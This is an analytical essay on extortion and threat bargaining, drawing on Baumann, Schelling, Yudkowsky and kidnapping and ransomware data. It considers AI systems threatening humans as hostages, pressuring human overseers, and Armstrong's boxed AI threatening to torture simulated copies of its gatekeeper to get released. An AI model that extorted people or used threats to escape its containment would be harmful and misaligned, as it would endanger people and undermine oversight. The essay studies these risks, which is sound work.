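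The counterthreat helps Bob only if it deters Alice. If anything, it gives him slightly more reason to pay, because a fight would cost him another $1,000. It might not deter Alice either, because a threatener who can change the demand could respond to a counterthreat of this size by asking for more instead of giving up. If Alice asked for $3,000 instead of $1,000, *r*₁ would be 1.2 and *r*₂ about 0.38, so her threat would satisfy Baumann's conditions again.

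Bob also has to convince Alice that he would use his button. By the time he would press it, his money would be gone, and pressing it would only put him $1,000 in debt. Baumann suspects that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. A victim could also promise to punish anyone who makes a threat, even if they never carry it out. But other agents may not be able to tell whether someone is arming for retaliation or for extortion, and if both sides use their weapons, the result can be worse than either threat alone.

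Baumann's real-world example is mutual deterrence in the Cold War. Neither superpower could sensibly have demanded money from the other under threat of nuclear attack. The harm would have been enormous compared with the demand, but the threatener would have had too much to lose.

A legal penalty can have a similar effect. Kohlberg and Neyman's regulator could leave everyone with nothing by withholding approval, so her position was worth 1.5 in a group of four where equal shares would be 1 each. They then suppose that withholding approval costs her *c*, which might be the expense of obstruction or the expected cost of a fine or prison term. Her position is then worth 1.5 − *c*/4, and once *c* reaches 2 she gets the same as everyone else.

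A fixed penalty would not work in a very large group, where the regulator would still get about a quarter of everything the group produces. The penalty has to grow with the damage. If it is a fraction *c* of the output she destroys, her share falls to (1 − *c*)²/4. A penalty of half the lost output therefore cuts her share by three quarters, from 25% to 6.25%. Her share falls this much because the penalty reduces both the number of possible disputes in which a refusal would give her side an advantage and the size of that advantage.

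### Other people who care about the same thing

Retaliation can also come from third parties. Baumann imagines that Alice's button would destroy $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If all ten would retaliate for an attack on any of them, Alice has less to gain from extorting one of them than from extorting Bob, and as much to lose. If they wouldn't, she can extort them separately without fear of the others. She could also threaten all ten at once, but then each would be tempted to refuse and hope the others paid. Anyone who paid might still suffer because someone else had refused.

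If a threat would hurt something that many agents value, they all have a reason to punish the threatener. Baumann stresses that these agents' power matters as well as their number. A threatener may therefore prefer a harm that only its victim minds to a worse one that would anger many others. It would also avoid harming something it values itself. Victims with unusual values are more exposed, unless other agents object to extortion as such and will punish it even when they don't care what happens to the target.

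Baumann thinks there is at best a weak argument here for agents to try to spread their values, because doing so makes extortionists more likely to target those values.

The retaliation might have to be severe to change the threatener's choice. In the three-fallback example, the threatener would have switched to the equipment only if third parties had made harming the people worse for it by more than 89.

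The reputation a threatener gains by carrying out a threat can hurt or help it. Other agents may refuse to deal with the threatener, which adds to its other losses. They may also fear it, as Baumann notes of the mafia, and so be more likely to believe its next threat. He expects the damage to outweigh the benefit in most cases but is far from certain.

### Threats that are too large to believe

Ellsberg used the term *critical risk* for the chance of punishment above which a victim should give in. In *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, the mathematician Bill Casselman gives the example of a victim who loses 20 by complying, 100 if the threatener follows through and nothing if it backs down. The critical risk is 20 divided by 100, or one in five.

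Ellsberg opened his lecture on blackmail with a New York bank teller who had recently faced such a choice. A grey-haired woman passed him a note saying that she would throw the glass of acid she was holding in his face, and that two men with her would see that somebody got shot. He gave her $3,420. He couldn't tell whether the liquid was really acid, but even a small chance was reason enough to comply, because the harm would be so serious and the money belonged to the bank.

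This is the best argument for making large threats. If the harm in Casselman's example rose from 100 to 1,000, the critical risk would fall from 20% to 2%. A threat that is ten times as bad is therefore more persuasive if the victim finds it more than a tenth as likely.

That can easily happen when the harm is out of all proportion to the demand. A government that threatened nuclear war over fishing rights would lose far more by carrying out the threat than it could gain from the fishing, and its opponent would know this. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, writes that no state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike unless it faced a threat to its existence. Such a threat can't deter every lesser challenge. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* concludes that nuclear weapons are poor tools for forcing other states to change their behaviour. Downes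 and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think that both sides of the debate over such threats take too little account of how states choose which threats to make.

Larger weapons can also frighten the victim into attacking first. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, applied the idea of critical risk to a Soviet leadership wondering whether the United States was about to strike. Suppose that peace is worth 100 to the Soviets, striking first is worth 40 and suffering a first strike is worth 0. They would prefer to strike first if they thought the chance of an American attack was above 60%, which is their critical risk. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put missiles in Europe that could do great damage but were easy to destroy on the ground. If the missiles lowered the value of suffering a first strike to −50 and barely changed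 the value of striking first, the critical risk would fall to about 40%. The Soviets might also think an American attack more likely, because the United States would have more to gain by going first.

*Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024) reports an online experiment with 742 people that tested a large, self-destructive threat. Pairs had a minute to agree how to divide 100 tokens. If they failed, each received a fallback payment of between 30 and 60 tokens, which both knew in advance. In two of the three versions, one player could respond to a failed negotiation by wiping out the other's payment, but would then receive only 9 tokens. Since the pair would not negotiate again, a player who cared only about money would never do this.

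Of the players with this option, 85% never used it. Players who had it got better terms when they reached a deal, but overall they earned no more than players in the version without it, and their partners earned less. Some players threw away tokens by using the option. Pairs were also more likely to make deals that left them jointly worse off than no deal when the option was available.

The results depended heavily on the ratio of harm to cost. Holders of the option did best when using it would make the other player lose 60 tokens and themselves 21. When they could visibly arm it during the talks, they earned 6.7 tokens more on average than without it. They gained nothing from the option when using it would make the other player lose 30 tokens and themselves 51. The stakes were small and the players were strangers, but the pattern fits Baumann's ratios.

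### Leaving something to chance

Threateners can make a disproportionate threat more believable by giving up some control over it. A threatener normally has to say that it *will* act, because saying that it *may* act admits that it is still free to back down. Schelling found an exception for threats whose outcome the threatener only partly controls. A government might never choose to start a nuclear war over a border dispute, but it could choose to send troops. Once they are fighting, false alarms, panicking officers and misread signals could lead to a nuclear war that neither side wanted. The opponent only has to believe that such a war might happen, even if it doubts that anyone would start one deliberately.

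A column on the History News Network illustrates this with two people at the edge of a cliff. If one gives in, the other wins a large prize. Nobody would believe a threat to jump and drag the other person over. But either can dance closer and closer to the edge, and win by accepting a higher risk of falling than the other will.

In the one-shot model, a one in twenty chance of a harm of 1,000 gives the victim an average loss of 50. The threatener's own average loss is also only a twentieth of what it would lose in the full disaster. If the threat fails, as Schelling pointed out, the threatener still has nineteen-to-one odds of escaping. It doesn't lose credibility if nothing happens, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. But the risk has to be real. A government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure they can keep control. It can't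 just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

The political scientist Rose McDermott adds that leaders' emotions can introduce chance in ways that theories of rational deterrence do not predict. Automation can instead make a threat believable by taking the decision away from people who might hesitate. National Affairs' *Credible Threats*, a roundup of research, describes survey experiments in which British members of parliament and members of the public considered a Russian invasion of Estonia. The experiments suggested that automated nuclear threats could increase both credibility and willingness to back down.

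*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) shows that a threatener that cannot commit to carrying out its threat has far more bargaining power if it can divide the harm into pieces. If it can cause the harm only once, and doing so would also hurt the threatener, a rational victim concedes nothing, just as Bob could refuse a selfish Alice. If it can do a little damage, or run a small risk of disaster, and then threaten to do so again, each step shows that it is serious and leaves the victim with more to lose. In some circumstances, the threatener can extract everything the victim would give up to avoid the full harm.

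Schwarz and Sonin apply the same reasoning to offices. A manager who can only threaten to fire a worker can't get much effort, because the worker only has to work hard enough to be worth keeping. The manager may get more effort if they can impose many small penalties, possibly without ever imposing one.

A small threat can also work alongside a large one. *Threading the Needle* (2025) considers a nuclear state that could win a limited victory with conventional forces and could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Its opponent can believe the threat of a conventional attack because the attack would be limited. It also has little reason to respond with nuclear weapons, since that would invite retaliation, so it backs down.

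### Knowing what the victim cares about

A threatener also has to know what its victim disvalues, and it loses more from a mistake when the threat is large. Suppose the threatener thinks there is only an even chance that the victim cares about the target of the large threat. A victim that doesn't care won't pay, so the chance of payment falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The threatener now expects to lose 10 instead of gaining 10, because three times in five it will have to carry out the threat and lose 30. If it is sure that the victim cares about money, a modest threat to the victim's money is safer.

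Baumann therefore suggests that potential victims could protect themselves by hiding or misrepresenting their values. Threateners also have secrets to protect. Schelling noted that proving that a weapon works may require revealing how it works, which helps the victim defend against it. A threatener can sometimes prove its intentions by carrying out part of the threat, but Baumann points out that this is impossible if the harm can happen only long after the dispute ends.

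A threatener therefore has to consider more than what the victim most disvalues. The victim must first believe in the harm enough to make giving in worthwhile. Among the threats that pass this test, the best one gives the most believable harm for its cost, allowing for how often it will fail. The worst possible outcome is the best threat only when it is believable and costs little to carry out. If carrying out the large threat in the table cost 1 instead of 30, the threatener could expect to gain 15.8 from it and would choose it over the small one. But if the victim thought the threatener had only a 4% chance of going through with it, a harm of 400 would amount to an expected loss of 16. That is less than the demand of 20, so the victim would do better to refuse.

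## Humans as hostages of an AI that cares about them

Suppose the victim is an AI system that protects people, and the threatener is an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. The protector controls a lot of metal and computing hardware, and the paperclip AI wants some of it. The paperclip AI isn't hostile to people, but threatening to harm them may still be its best way to get those resources.

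Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a similar case, in which an AI controls important financial or economic resources, giving other AI systems an incentive to extort it. If the AI also infers what people want and acts on it, the extorters might threaten to violate those wants in the most effective way, which could mean killing people. Baumann notes that this assumes the threatener has the power to do so.

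### How people become the target

The paperclip AI first has to find out what the protector cares about. It could read what the developers have published about the protector's goals, or watch what the protector uses the most resources to keep safe. It then lists the harms it could cause and estimates how bad each would be for the protector and for itself. In the example with three fallbacks, it would gain 4.5 by threatening the equipment and 49 by threatening the people.

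The protector doesn't have to care about people very much for this to happen. If it gave their welfare half as much weight, it would lose 50 instead of 100 if they were harmed, and the threat would still yield 24. The equipment becomes the better target only when the weight falls below 11% of its original level.

If the protector threatened the paperclip AI instead, it would target factories or paperclips, and no one would need to suffer. People living near the factories might die if the protector carried out the threat, but their deaths would put no extra pressure on the paperclip AI.

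Baumann points out that threateners choose threats based on what they believe about their victim's values, and those beliefs may be wrong. An AI that only pretended to care about people could therefore lead others to threaten them just as if it did care. It would have no reason of its own to give in, so people might be in more danger than if its concern were real.

### The minimum of a value function

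Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argued that an AI with a complete grasp of human values would single out the worst possible outcome as the best threat against it. He writes *V* for the true human value function, which scores every outcome by how good it is by human standards. His argument has six steps:

1. Developers build an AI that contains an explicit representation of *V*, and they succeed in making it pursue *V*.
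2. Anything that contains enough information to identify *V* also contains enough to identify its minimum, the outcome with the lowest score.
3. An AI that pursues *V* would lose more by ending up at that minimum than in any other way.
4. The developers are not certain that the AI is immune to extortion.
5. If it isn't immune, the minimum of *V* is the most effective threat against it.
6. This could make it more likely that some agent brings about an outcome near the minimum.

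Yudkowsky also worried about a fault that reversed the AI's goal, so that it minimised *V* instead of maximising it. *The AI Alignment Paradox* describes a related danger in present-day models. Training that separates good behaviour cleanly from bad may make it easier for an attacker to swap the two. An AI gives in to extortion because it cares about what its developers wanted it to care about, so extortion requires no fault or tampering.

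The second step is hard to avoid. A commenter on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an online copy of the same essay, couldn't see how an AI would learn what people value without learning just as much about what they disvalue. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that with being in pain. Yudkowsky's remedy was to leave the worst outcomes out of the AI's goals.

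The fifth step is weaker because it ignores the resources needed to carry out the threat. Bringing about the minimum of *V* would presumably take all the matter and energy within reach, leaving a paperclip AI with nothing to make paperclips from. The AI also gains nothing by threatening more harm than it needs to extract everything the protector has. It would more likely threaten the worst thing it can do with few resources, which could still be terrible.

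The threatener also doesn't need to see the AI's representation of *V*. People have written a great deal about what they dread, and any capable AI could read it. Removing the worst outcomes from the protector's goals therefore wouldn't hide what people dread. It could help only by changing which outcomes the protector would make concessions to prevent.

### Why the minimum may be worse than death

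Yudkowsky calls an outcome *hyperexistential* if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Sotala and Gloor offer some evidence that people recognise such fates. In a survey they cite, most seriously ill hospital patients rated being bedridden, depending on a feeding tube, or losing control of bladder and bowels as worse than death. The patients were judging these conditions in advance, and people often adapt. But several countries allow voluntary euthanasia, and some people have chosen it over living with their condition.

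Killing someone takes away only the value of their life, but torture can make that life worse than no life at all. Suppose the AI protecting humans values a good life at 1, no life at 0 and a life of torture at −10. By its values, killing someone with a good life is a loss of 1, while torturing that person instead is a loss of 11.

The protector's ethics determine how much worse than death the minimum is. Sotala and Gloor explain that a classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, might accept a great deal of suffering in exchange for even more happiness. An AI with this view would refuse to hand over hardware that could support enough happy lives in the future. An AI that gave little or no weight to creating new happy people would hand it over more readily.

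The AI most vulnerable to threats against humans it cares about might be one that believed no amount of happiness could make up for torture. It would give up everything it had to prevent a single case, unless it expected giving in to lead to more torture elsewhere.

### Killing hostages or keeping them alive

Once a hostage is dead, the protector has nothing left to gain by giving in. *The Hannibal Directive and the Dark Politics of Hostages* quotes a similar point that Shaul Mofaz, then Israel's chief of staff, made in 1999. He said that an abducted soldier, unlike a dead one, is "a national problem."

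A threatener can also adjust how badly it treats a living hostage. Schwarz and Sonin found that a threatener gains power by dividing a harm into pieces. This suggests that pain gives more leverage than death when there is only one hostage, because the threatener can stop the pain and start it again. With thousands of hostages this advantage is smaller, since the threatener can also kill them one at a time.

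Suppose the paperclip AI can hurt a hostage for ten years, and the protector disvalues each year at 10 units. At the start, the protector could prevent 100 units of harm by giving in. Four years later it could prevent only 60, because giving in can't undo what the hostage has already suffered. But if the threatener can keep extending the hostage's life, as it might with a mind that runs on a computer, it can keep the preventable harm at 100 units or raise it.

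A threatener may gain little from being able to threaten the same hostage again. Suppose the protector would pay up to 100 to end a threat permanently, but thinks there is an 80% chance after each payment that the threatener will repeat the demand. It would have to pay five times on average, so it should refuse any demand above 20. The threatener can therefore expect at most 100 in total, which is also the most it could get if it could promise to ask only once.

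Holding people captive has other drawbacks for the threatener. It has to feed and guard them, and the protector has time to plan a rescue. Killing them quickly avoids these problems, as does threatening people the threatener could reach but hasn't captured.

### What makes a good hostage

Hostages can also serve as security for a promise. In ancient China, states exchanged "hostage sons", usually princes. In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson analysed business contracts in these terms, and he restated the analysis in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

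In Williamson's model, a buyer orders goods that a producer can make most efficiently by investing in special equipment. The equipment has no other use, so the producer loses the investment if the buyer cancels. To reassure the producer, the buyer can offer a hostage, such as a sum of money, and give it up if they cancel. The hostage is worth *h* to the buyer and α*h* to the producer, where α ranges from 0 to 1.

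For example, suppose the equipment costs $10 and making the goods costs another $20. The buyer will be able to resell them for anything from nothing to $100, with every amount equally likely, but won't know how much until after the producer has bought the equipment. Williamson assumes that competition leaves the producer just breaking even. His equations then give these prices:

| Hostage | Worth to the buyer | Worth to the producer | Price of the goods |
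|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $35.50 |
| Worthless to the producer | $10 | $0 | $33 |
| Money | $10 | $10 | $30 |

The worthless hostage lowers the price because the buyer will cancel less often to avoid losing it. Money is the better hostage on these figures because it lowers the price further by also compensating the producer when the buyer does cancel.

If the hostage is money, the producer is tempted to provoke a cancellation, or to claim one on a technicality, and keep it. When the hostage only has to show that the buyer is reliable, Williamson recommends something that the buyer values but that is worthless to the producer. He gives the example of a king who must give one of his two daughters as a hostage and is known to cherish them equally, and writes that the king "is better advised to offer the ugly one."

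Humans held by a paperclip AI are close to ideal hostages, because their protector values them highly and the paperclip AI has almost no use for them, though it might use the atoms in their bodies. Once its demands were met, it would gain little by keeping them unless it meant to threaten them again. The protector therefore has more reason to trust that meeting the demands will free them.

The threat is also harder to believe because the paperclip AI gains nothing directly by hurting anyone after the protector refuses its demand. By contrast, a producer holding a buyer's money will want to keep it if the buyer cancels.

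A holder can also overestimate how much the hostage matters to the other side. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives the example of John Marshall, who handed his second son, William, to King Stephen of England as security for an agreement. John broke the agreement and prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had another son and could make more. Stephen couldn't bring himself to do it, and William survived. An AI indifferent to people would not have had Stephen's scruples. But it would have had as little to gain as he did from killing William, unless it wanted others to believe its next threat.

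### Minds created in order to be threatened

A threatener that could create conscious minds would not need to capture anyone. Bostrom raised this possibility in his sentence about mistreating sentient simulations. The paperclip AI wants as many paperclips as possible, so it is no worse off if a threatener makes new ones and then melts them. To hurt it, the threatener has to attack the paperclips and factories it already has, which the AI can guard. But guarding existing people would not be enough for the protector, which disvalues suffering wherever it occurs, because a threatener could still create new minds and torture them.

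The hostages would not have to resemble humans. Sotala and Gloor mention that a civilisation might carry out extortion by building computing hardware that produced as much suffering as possible per unit of energy. An AI that cared only about humans and very similar minds would give a threatener no reason to create stranger ones. But it would also have no reason to help those stranger minds if something else made them suffer.

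In 2010, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published a thought experiment about simulated hostages. An AI is confined to a "box", a computer from which it can only talk to its gatekeeper, Dave. It tells Dave that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that it will put the copies in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, give them the same experiences he has had since, and torture them only if they decide not to release the AI. Then it asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

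In the first part of this threat, the copies are the hostages, so it works only if Dave cares about them. The AI's question makes Dave himself a possible hostage, so it could also frighten a selfish gatekeeper. If there are a million copies and Dave cannot tell whether he is one, he might put his chance of being the original at about one in a million.

Elga defended this kind of reasoning with a story in which Dr Evil learns that he has a duplicate, who will be tortured unless it surrenders. Elga argued that since Dr Evil can't tell which of them he is, he should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and he ought to surrender.

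Armstrong's scenario assumes that a computer program can be conscious and suffer, which Sotala and Gloor treat as an open question. If suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, few programs may be capable of it. The AI must also have enough computing power to run millions of minds and enough information about Dave to copy him, although it may only ever have exchanged text with him. A rough imitation that could suffer would still be a hostage, but its experiences might differ so much from Dave's that he would have no reason to wonder whether he was the imitation.

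The threat also assumes that a million copies matter more than one. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises the question of how to count minds that run the same program on the same inputs and so have the same experiences. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes an "Ignore-Copies" view, on which extra copies of a painful experience add no pain because the number of physical copies is not well defined. If Dave held this view, a million identical copies would count as one. But the AI could easily get around this by making each copy's experiences slightly different.

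Proof may be the hardest requirement for the threatener to meet. A protector can often check that a human hostage exists and is in danger, but a threatener that claims to hold a million digital minds might be running none, or only a program that prints descriptions of pain. It could let the protector inspect its hardware, but that would show the protector where to attack. Even a complete inspection would reveal only what the program computes, and people could agree about that and still disagree about whether it felt anything.

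These doubts may not be enough to defeat the threat. Suppose the protector thinks there is a one in five chance that such programs can suffer, and an even chance that the threatener has made them. A threat to a million copies would then count as much as a threat to 100,000 that certainly exist and can suffer. If the protector's doubts stayed the same however many copies the threatener claimed, the threatener could always overcome them by claiming more. But claiming more would not help if the protector found two million copies only half as believable as one million.

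### Whether better alignment makes people better hostages

Yudkowsky's argument seems to imply that people become better hostages as AI systems share more human values. The bargaining model gives the same result if nothing else changes. In the three-fallback example, each extra percentage point of weight that the protector gives to people's welfare raises the payment by half a unit.

But a protector that cares more about people will also do more to defend them. If it could stop nine attacks out of ten, and each attempt still cost the threatener 2, the expected harm would fall from 100 to 10 and the payment from 49 to 4. The threatener would then do slightly better by threatening the equipment, if the protector had left that undefended. Defences around people would not protect minds that the threatener had created on its own hardware, and the protector would have to attack to save them.

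*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI could make coercion easier and more widespread if its ability to attack computer systems improves faster than its ability to defend them. The protector could also keep its wealth in forms that a threatener can't use. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives knowledge as an example, though some knowledge might be very useful to a paperclip AI.

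The protector can prepare a counterthreat against the paperclip AI's factories without wanting to hurt anyone. This might deter the paperclip AI, unless the factories are in the middle of cities, where attacking them could hurt people.

Other agents may also help deter such threats, since most people, and any other AI systems that shared their values, would object to the torture of human beings. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that agents who object to the harm itself will object even when it is threatened as retaliation, which agents who object only to extortion may tolerate.

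When more agents care about people, however, a threatener can make demands of more of them. Several threateners might also target the same protector, each trying to outdo the others with a larger threat, which Baumann calls a "threat auction". The protector could not meet all their demands, so some threateners would be more likely to carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively thinks such auctions would not work well, because facing so many demands would make refusing them all more attractive.

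It would also help if the threatener cared about people, but perhaps not much. Suppose it cared half as much as the protector, so that it would lose 52 instead of 2 by harming them. It could still gain 24 by threatening them, compared with 4.5 by threatening the equipment. If talks always succeed, as Nash assumed, it would have to care almost nine-tenths as much as the protector before it switched to the equipment. If talks sometimes failed whichever threat it made, a threatener that cared half as much would switch once the chance of failure rose above about 28%.

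A threatener can make demands of people directly, even if no AI cares about them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of an AI that threatens to reveal private information it has gathered through surveillance. It could instead threaten an AI that acts for people, for instance by hacking that AI to limit its resources. If human overseers can order the AI that protects people to hand over its hardware, the threatener may find it easier to frighten the overseers than to persuade that AI.

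Making AI systems indifferent to people would be a poor way to protect people. An indifferent AI would concede nothing to a threatener to save them, but it would also have no reason of its own to keep them alive.

How much alignment adds to people's exposure to threats depends on who controls the resources the threatener wants. If people own 100 units, the threatener can get 49 from them directly, assuming they disvalue the harm as much as the protector does. An AI's concern for them then adds little. If people own only 10 units and the AI owns 90, the threatener can get at most 10 from the people. It can get 49 from the AI, but only if the AI cares what happens to the people.

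## What kidnapping, ransomware and nuclear deterrence show

Bargaining theory predicts that threateners look for whatever their victims most disvalue. Its predictions about how often they carry out their threats are less clear. In Nash's model they never do, but a threatener that has committed itself and misjudged its victim will sometimes have to. Kidnapping, ransomware and nuclear deterrence offer a rough test of these predictions, although the records have large gaps, partly because people who pay ransoms rarely disclose it.

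### How kidnappers set a ransom

The economist Reinhard Selten modelled kidnapping as a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family in *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976). The kidnapper demands a ransom, the family makes an offer, and the kidnapper either accepts it and releases the hostage or kills the hostage. Killing gains him nothing, so a family that thought him rational would never pay. Selten therefore assumed that a kidnapper who is offered less than he demanded might kill anyway. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates the game and calls this a "non-rational" decision. Its probability is *a* if the family offers nothing, and it falls steadily to zero as the offer approaches the full demand.

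Suppose the hostage's death would be as bad for the family as losing $1 million, and *a* is 0.5. The police have a one in five chance of catching the kidnapper and recovering the ransom, whatever he does with the hostage. His best demand is about $417,000, the most the family will pay in full. In general it is *a*/(1 + *a*) × *W*/(1 − *q*), where *W* is the family's loss if the hostage dies and *q* is the chance of capture. If the family's loss doubles, so does the ransom. (Better policing also raises the ransom, because a family that expects to get its money back will pay more, but it still makes kidnapping less profitable.)

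A kidnapper choosing between hostages would therefore take the one whose death the family would mind most, which matches the first prediction. The family always pays in this model, so he never kills the hostage. Iqbal and his colleagues add that killing might be rational if the police were more likely to catch him after a release, perhaps because the freed hostage could identify him.

Real kidnappers don't know *W*, so they try to find out. In The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business*, Anja Shortland, who studies the economics of crime at King's College London, says that kidnappers open with an enormous demand and watch the response. If someone offers a million dollars straight away, they conclude that they can get much more. They then apply harder and harder "squeezes". Shortland (2019) warns in *Held to ransom* that if the family promises more money after each threat of violence,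 the kidnappers will repeat and escalate the threat until it stops working.

Professional negotiators try to keep kidnappers from learning how much ransom they could get, so they prefer to have a poor relative or a struggling subsidiary speak to the kidnappers. Firms don't tell their employees about kidnap insurance, so a hostage can't reveal it. The kidnappers release the hostage when they no longer expect to gain enough to make holding the hostage longer worthwhile.

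Kidnappers nearly always release their hostages. Shortland reports in Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016) that about 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnappings come home safely. When a case goes wrong, the usual causes are existing illnesses and escape attempts. The New York Review of Books, citing Shortland's book, puts the figure for all kidnappings at around 90%, usually after a ransom is paid. So most victims pay, but often only a small fraction of the first demand. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta returned hostages within a week for about $10,000.

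Insured hostages are a favourable sample because their employers can pay and have expert help. About 20 firms at Lloyd's of London sell or reinsure all kidnap insurance, and they share information to keep ransoms down. Shortland's *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2016) argues that they must keep ransoms down because unusually large profits set off kidnapping booms. For decades, Somali pirates took a few ships a year for low six-figure ransoms, until nervous negotiators set off a boom by offering millions.

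Reputation can discourage killing or encourage it. One kidnapper explained that nobody negotiates with a man known for shooting his hostages. But after kidnappers killed John Ridsdel in 2016, the political scientist Aisha Ahmad argued in *The killing of Canadian hostage John Ridsdel* (University of Toronto) that kidnappers have to kill when nobody pays, or they lose credibility. Both claims can be true, because families have a reason to pay a kidnapper who kills only after a refusal, but not one who kills even after taking the money.

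### Governments that pay and governments that refuse

Terrorists kill their hostages more often. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) counted at least 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage abroad since 2001. Their captors murdered 90, about 8%. Americans made up roughly a fifth of the hostages but almost half of those murdered.

The United States and Britain were the only countries examined that strictly refused to make concessions. Jihadist groups freed 25% of their American hostages and 33% of their British ones, compared with 81% of those from the rest of the European Union, where several governments are known to pay. The Islamic State held four Americans in Syria. It murdered three, and the fourth died in captivity. It released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages there. A statistical analysis in *Terrorist Kidnappings for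 Ransom* (Mullen, 2015) also found that paying makes captors significantly less likely to kill.

The US policy dates from 1973, when Palestinian gunmen seized diplomats in Khartoum and President Nixon told reporters that his government would not give in to blackmail. The gunmen heard the news and hours later carried out their threat, murdering two Americans and a Belgian, as RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) recounts.

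These comparisons can't show how many hostages a government would save by paying. ISIS had reasons to kill Americans whatever their government did, since the United States was its most prominent enemy. A policy of refusal also changes who takes hostages, because if kidnappers who want money avoid Americans, those who still take Americans are more likely to want publicity or revenge. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, adds that some terrorists make demands they know the government will reject, so that they can murder their hostages and blame the government for being callous.

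One country's policy can also affect another country's hostages. When only some governments negotiate, terrorists abuse hostages from countries that refuse, to frighten the governments that might pay, according to King's College London's *Uncoordinated international ban on terrorist kidnap for ransom demands* (2017). An American hostage may therefore die partly because a European government is paying ransoms.

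It is even harder to tell whether refusal deters kidnapping. New America found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens were taken: 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. But Italy has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and these totals don't account for how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach. Kidnappers may not know a government's policy, may not care about it, or may not believe it. Despite its policy of refusal, the United States secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon.

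Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, looked instead at how kidnappings changed over time in three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013.

Paying ransoms could save hostages but also lead to more kidnappings. If ten people were kidnapped under a policy of refusal, New America's figures for Americans suggest that seven or eight would not come home. If paying led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings and the European figures applied, there would be 16 to 19 hostages, of whom three or four would not come home. This comparison favours paying, but it treats both sets of figures as causal and ignores what terrorists do with the money.

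### Ransomware

Early ransomware locked a victim's files and offered to sell the key. The harm had already begun when the demand arrived, so the victim didn't have to wonder whether the gang meant it. But firms with good backups could refuse, and gangs increasingly stole files and threatened to publish them. Coveware, a company that helps extortion victims, saw data theft in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, according to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026).

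Stealing data is quicker and quieter than locking files, but it has become much weaker leverage. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows the gang CL0P, which repeatedly exploited flaws in widely used software to steal from many organisations at once.

| Software and year | Organisations affected | Estimated share that paid |
|---|---|---|
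| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None in Coveware's cases |

The files from Cleo were not very sensitive, which may explain the last row. But in 2025 CL0P stole sensitive business records through Oracle software, and most of the firms couldn't tell what it had taken. It still got one of the weakest responses of its campaigns.

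The victims presumably still disliked the thought of publication, but they had learned that paying might not prevent it. Schelling's point about assurances applies here, because a victim can test a decryption key immediately but can't check that a gang has deleted every copy of a file. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found data that it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer data from the software firm Klue and reportedly received a ransom. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes how a second gang then turned out to have samples of the same data.

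Across all of Coveware's cases, the share of victims who paid fell from 36% in the second quarter of 2024 to 26% a year later and 19% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. In cases of theft alone, the share was 15%. Both rates rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

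Other counts also show a fall, though they measure different things. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis puts the payment rate at 28.8% in 2025, down from 63.8% in 2024, as reported in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, gives just under 21% for the security firm GuidePoint's clients in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier. The 2026 figure is based on only about six payments in 29 unusually severe cases. Gangs still claimed a record 2,627 attacks that quarter, according to Coker (2026), in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*.

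Some gangs choose victims much as the theory predicts. The Silent Ransom Group steals confidential client records from prominent law firms, for which exposure could be ruinous. A few large payments to the group helped raise the average ransom payment Coveware recorded to $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, although the median was only $150,000. Someone later leaked the group's chat logs, which identified several victims who had paid for secrecy. Other extortionists harass executives personally, for example by making false emergency calls that send armed police after them. But many attackers choose whichever victim is easiest to break into, so ease of access can matter as much as how badly a victim wants to avoid the harm.

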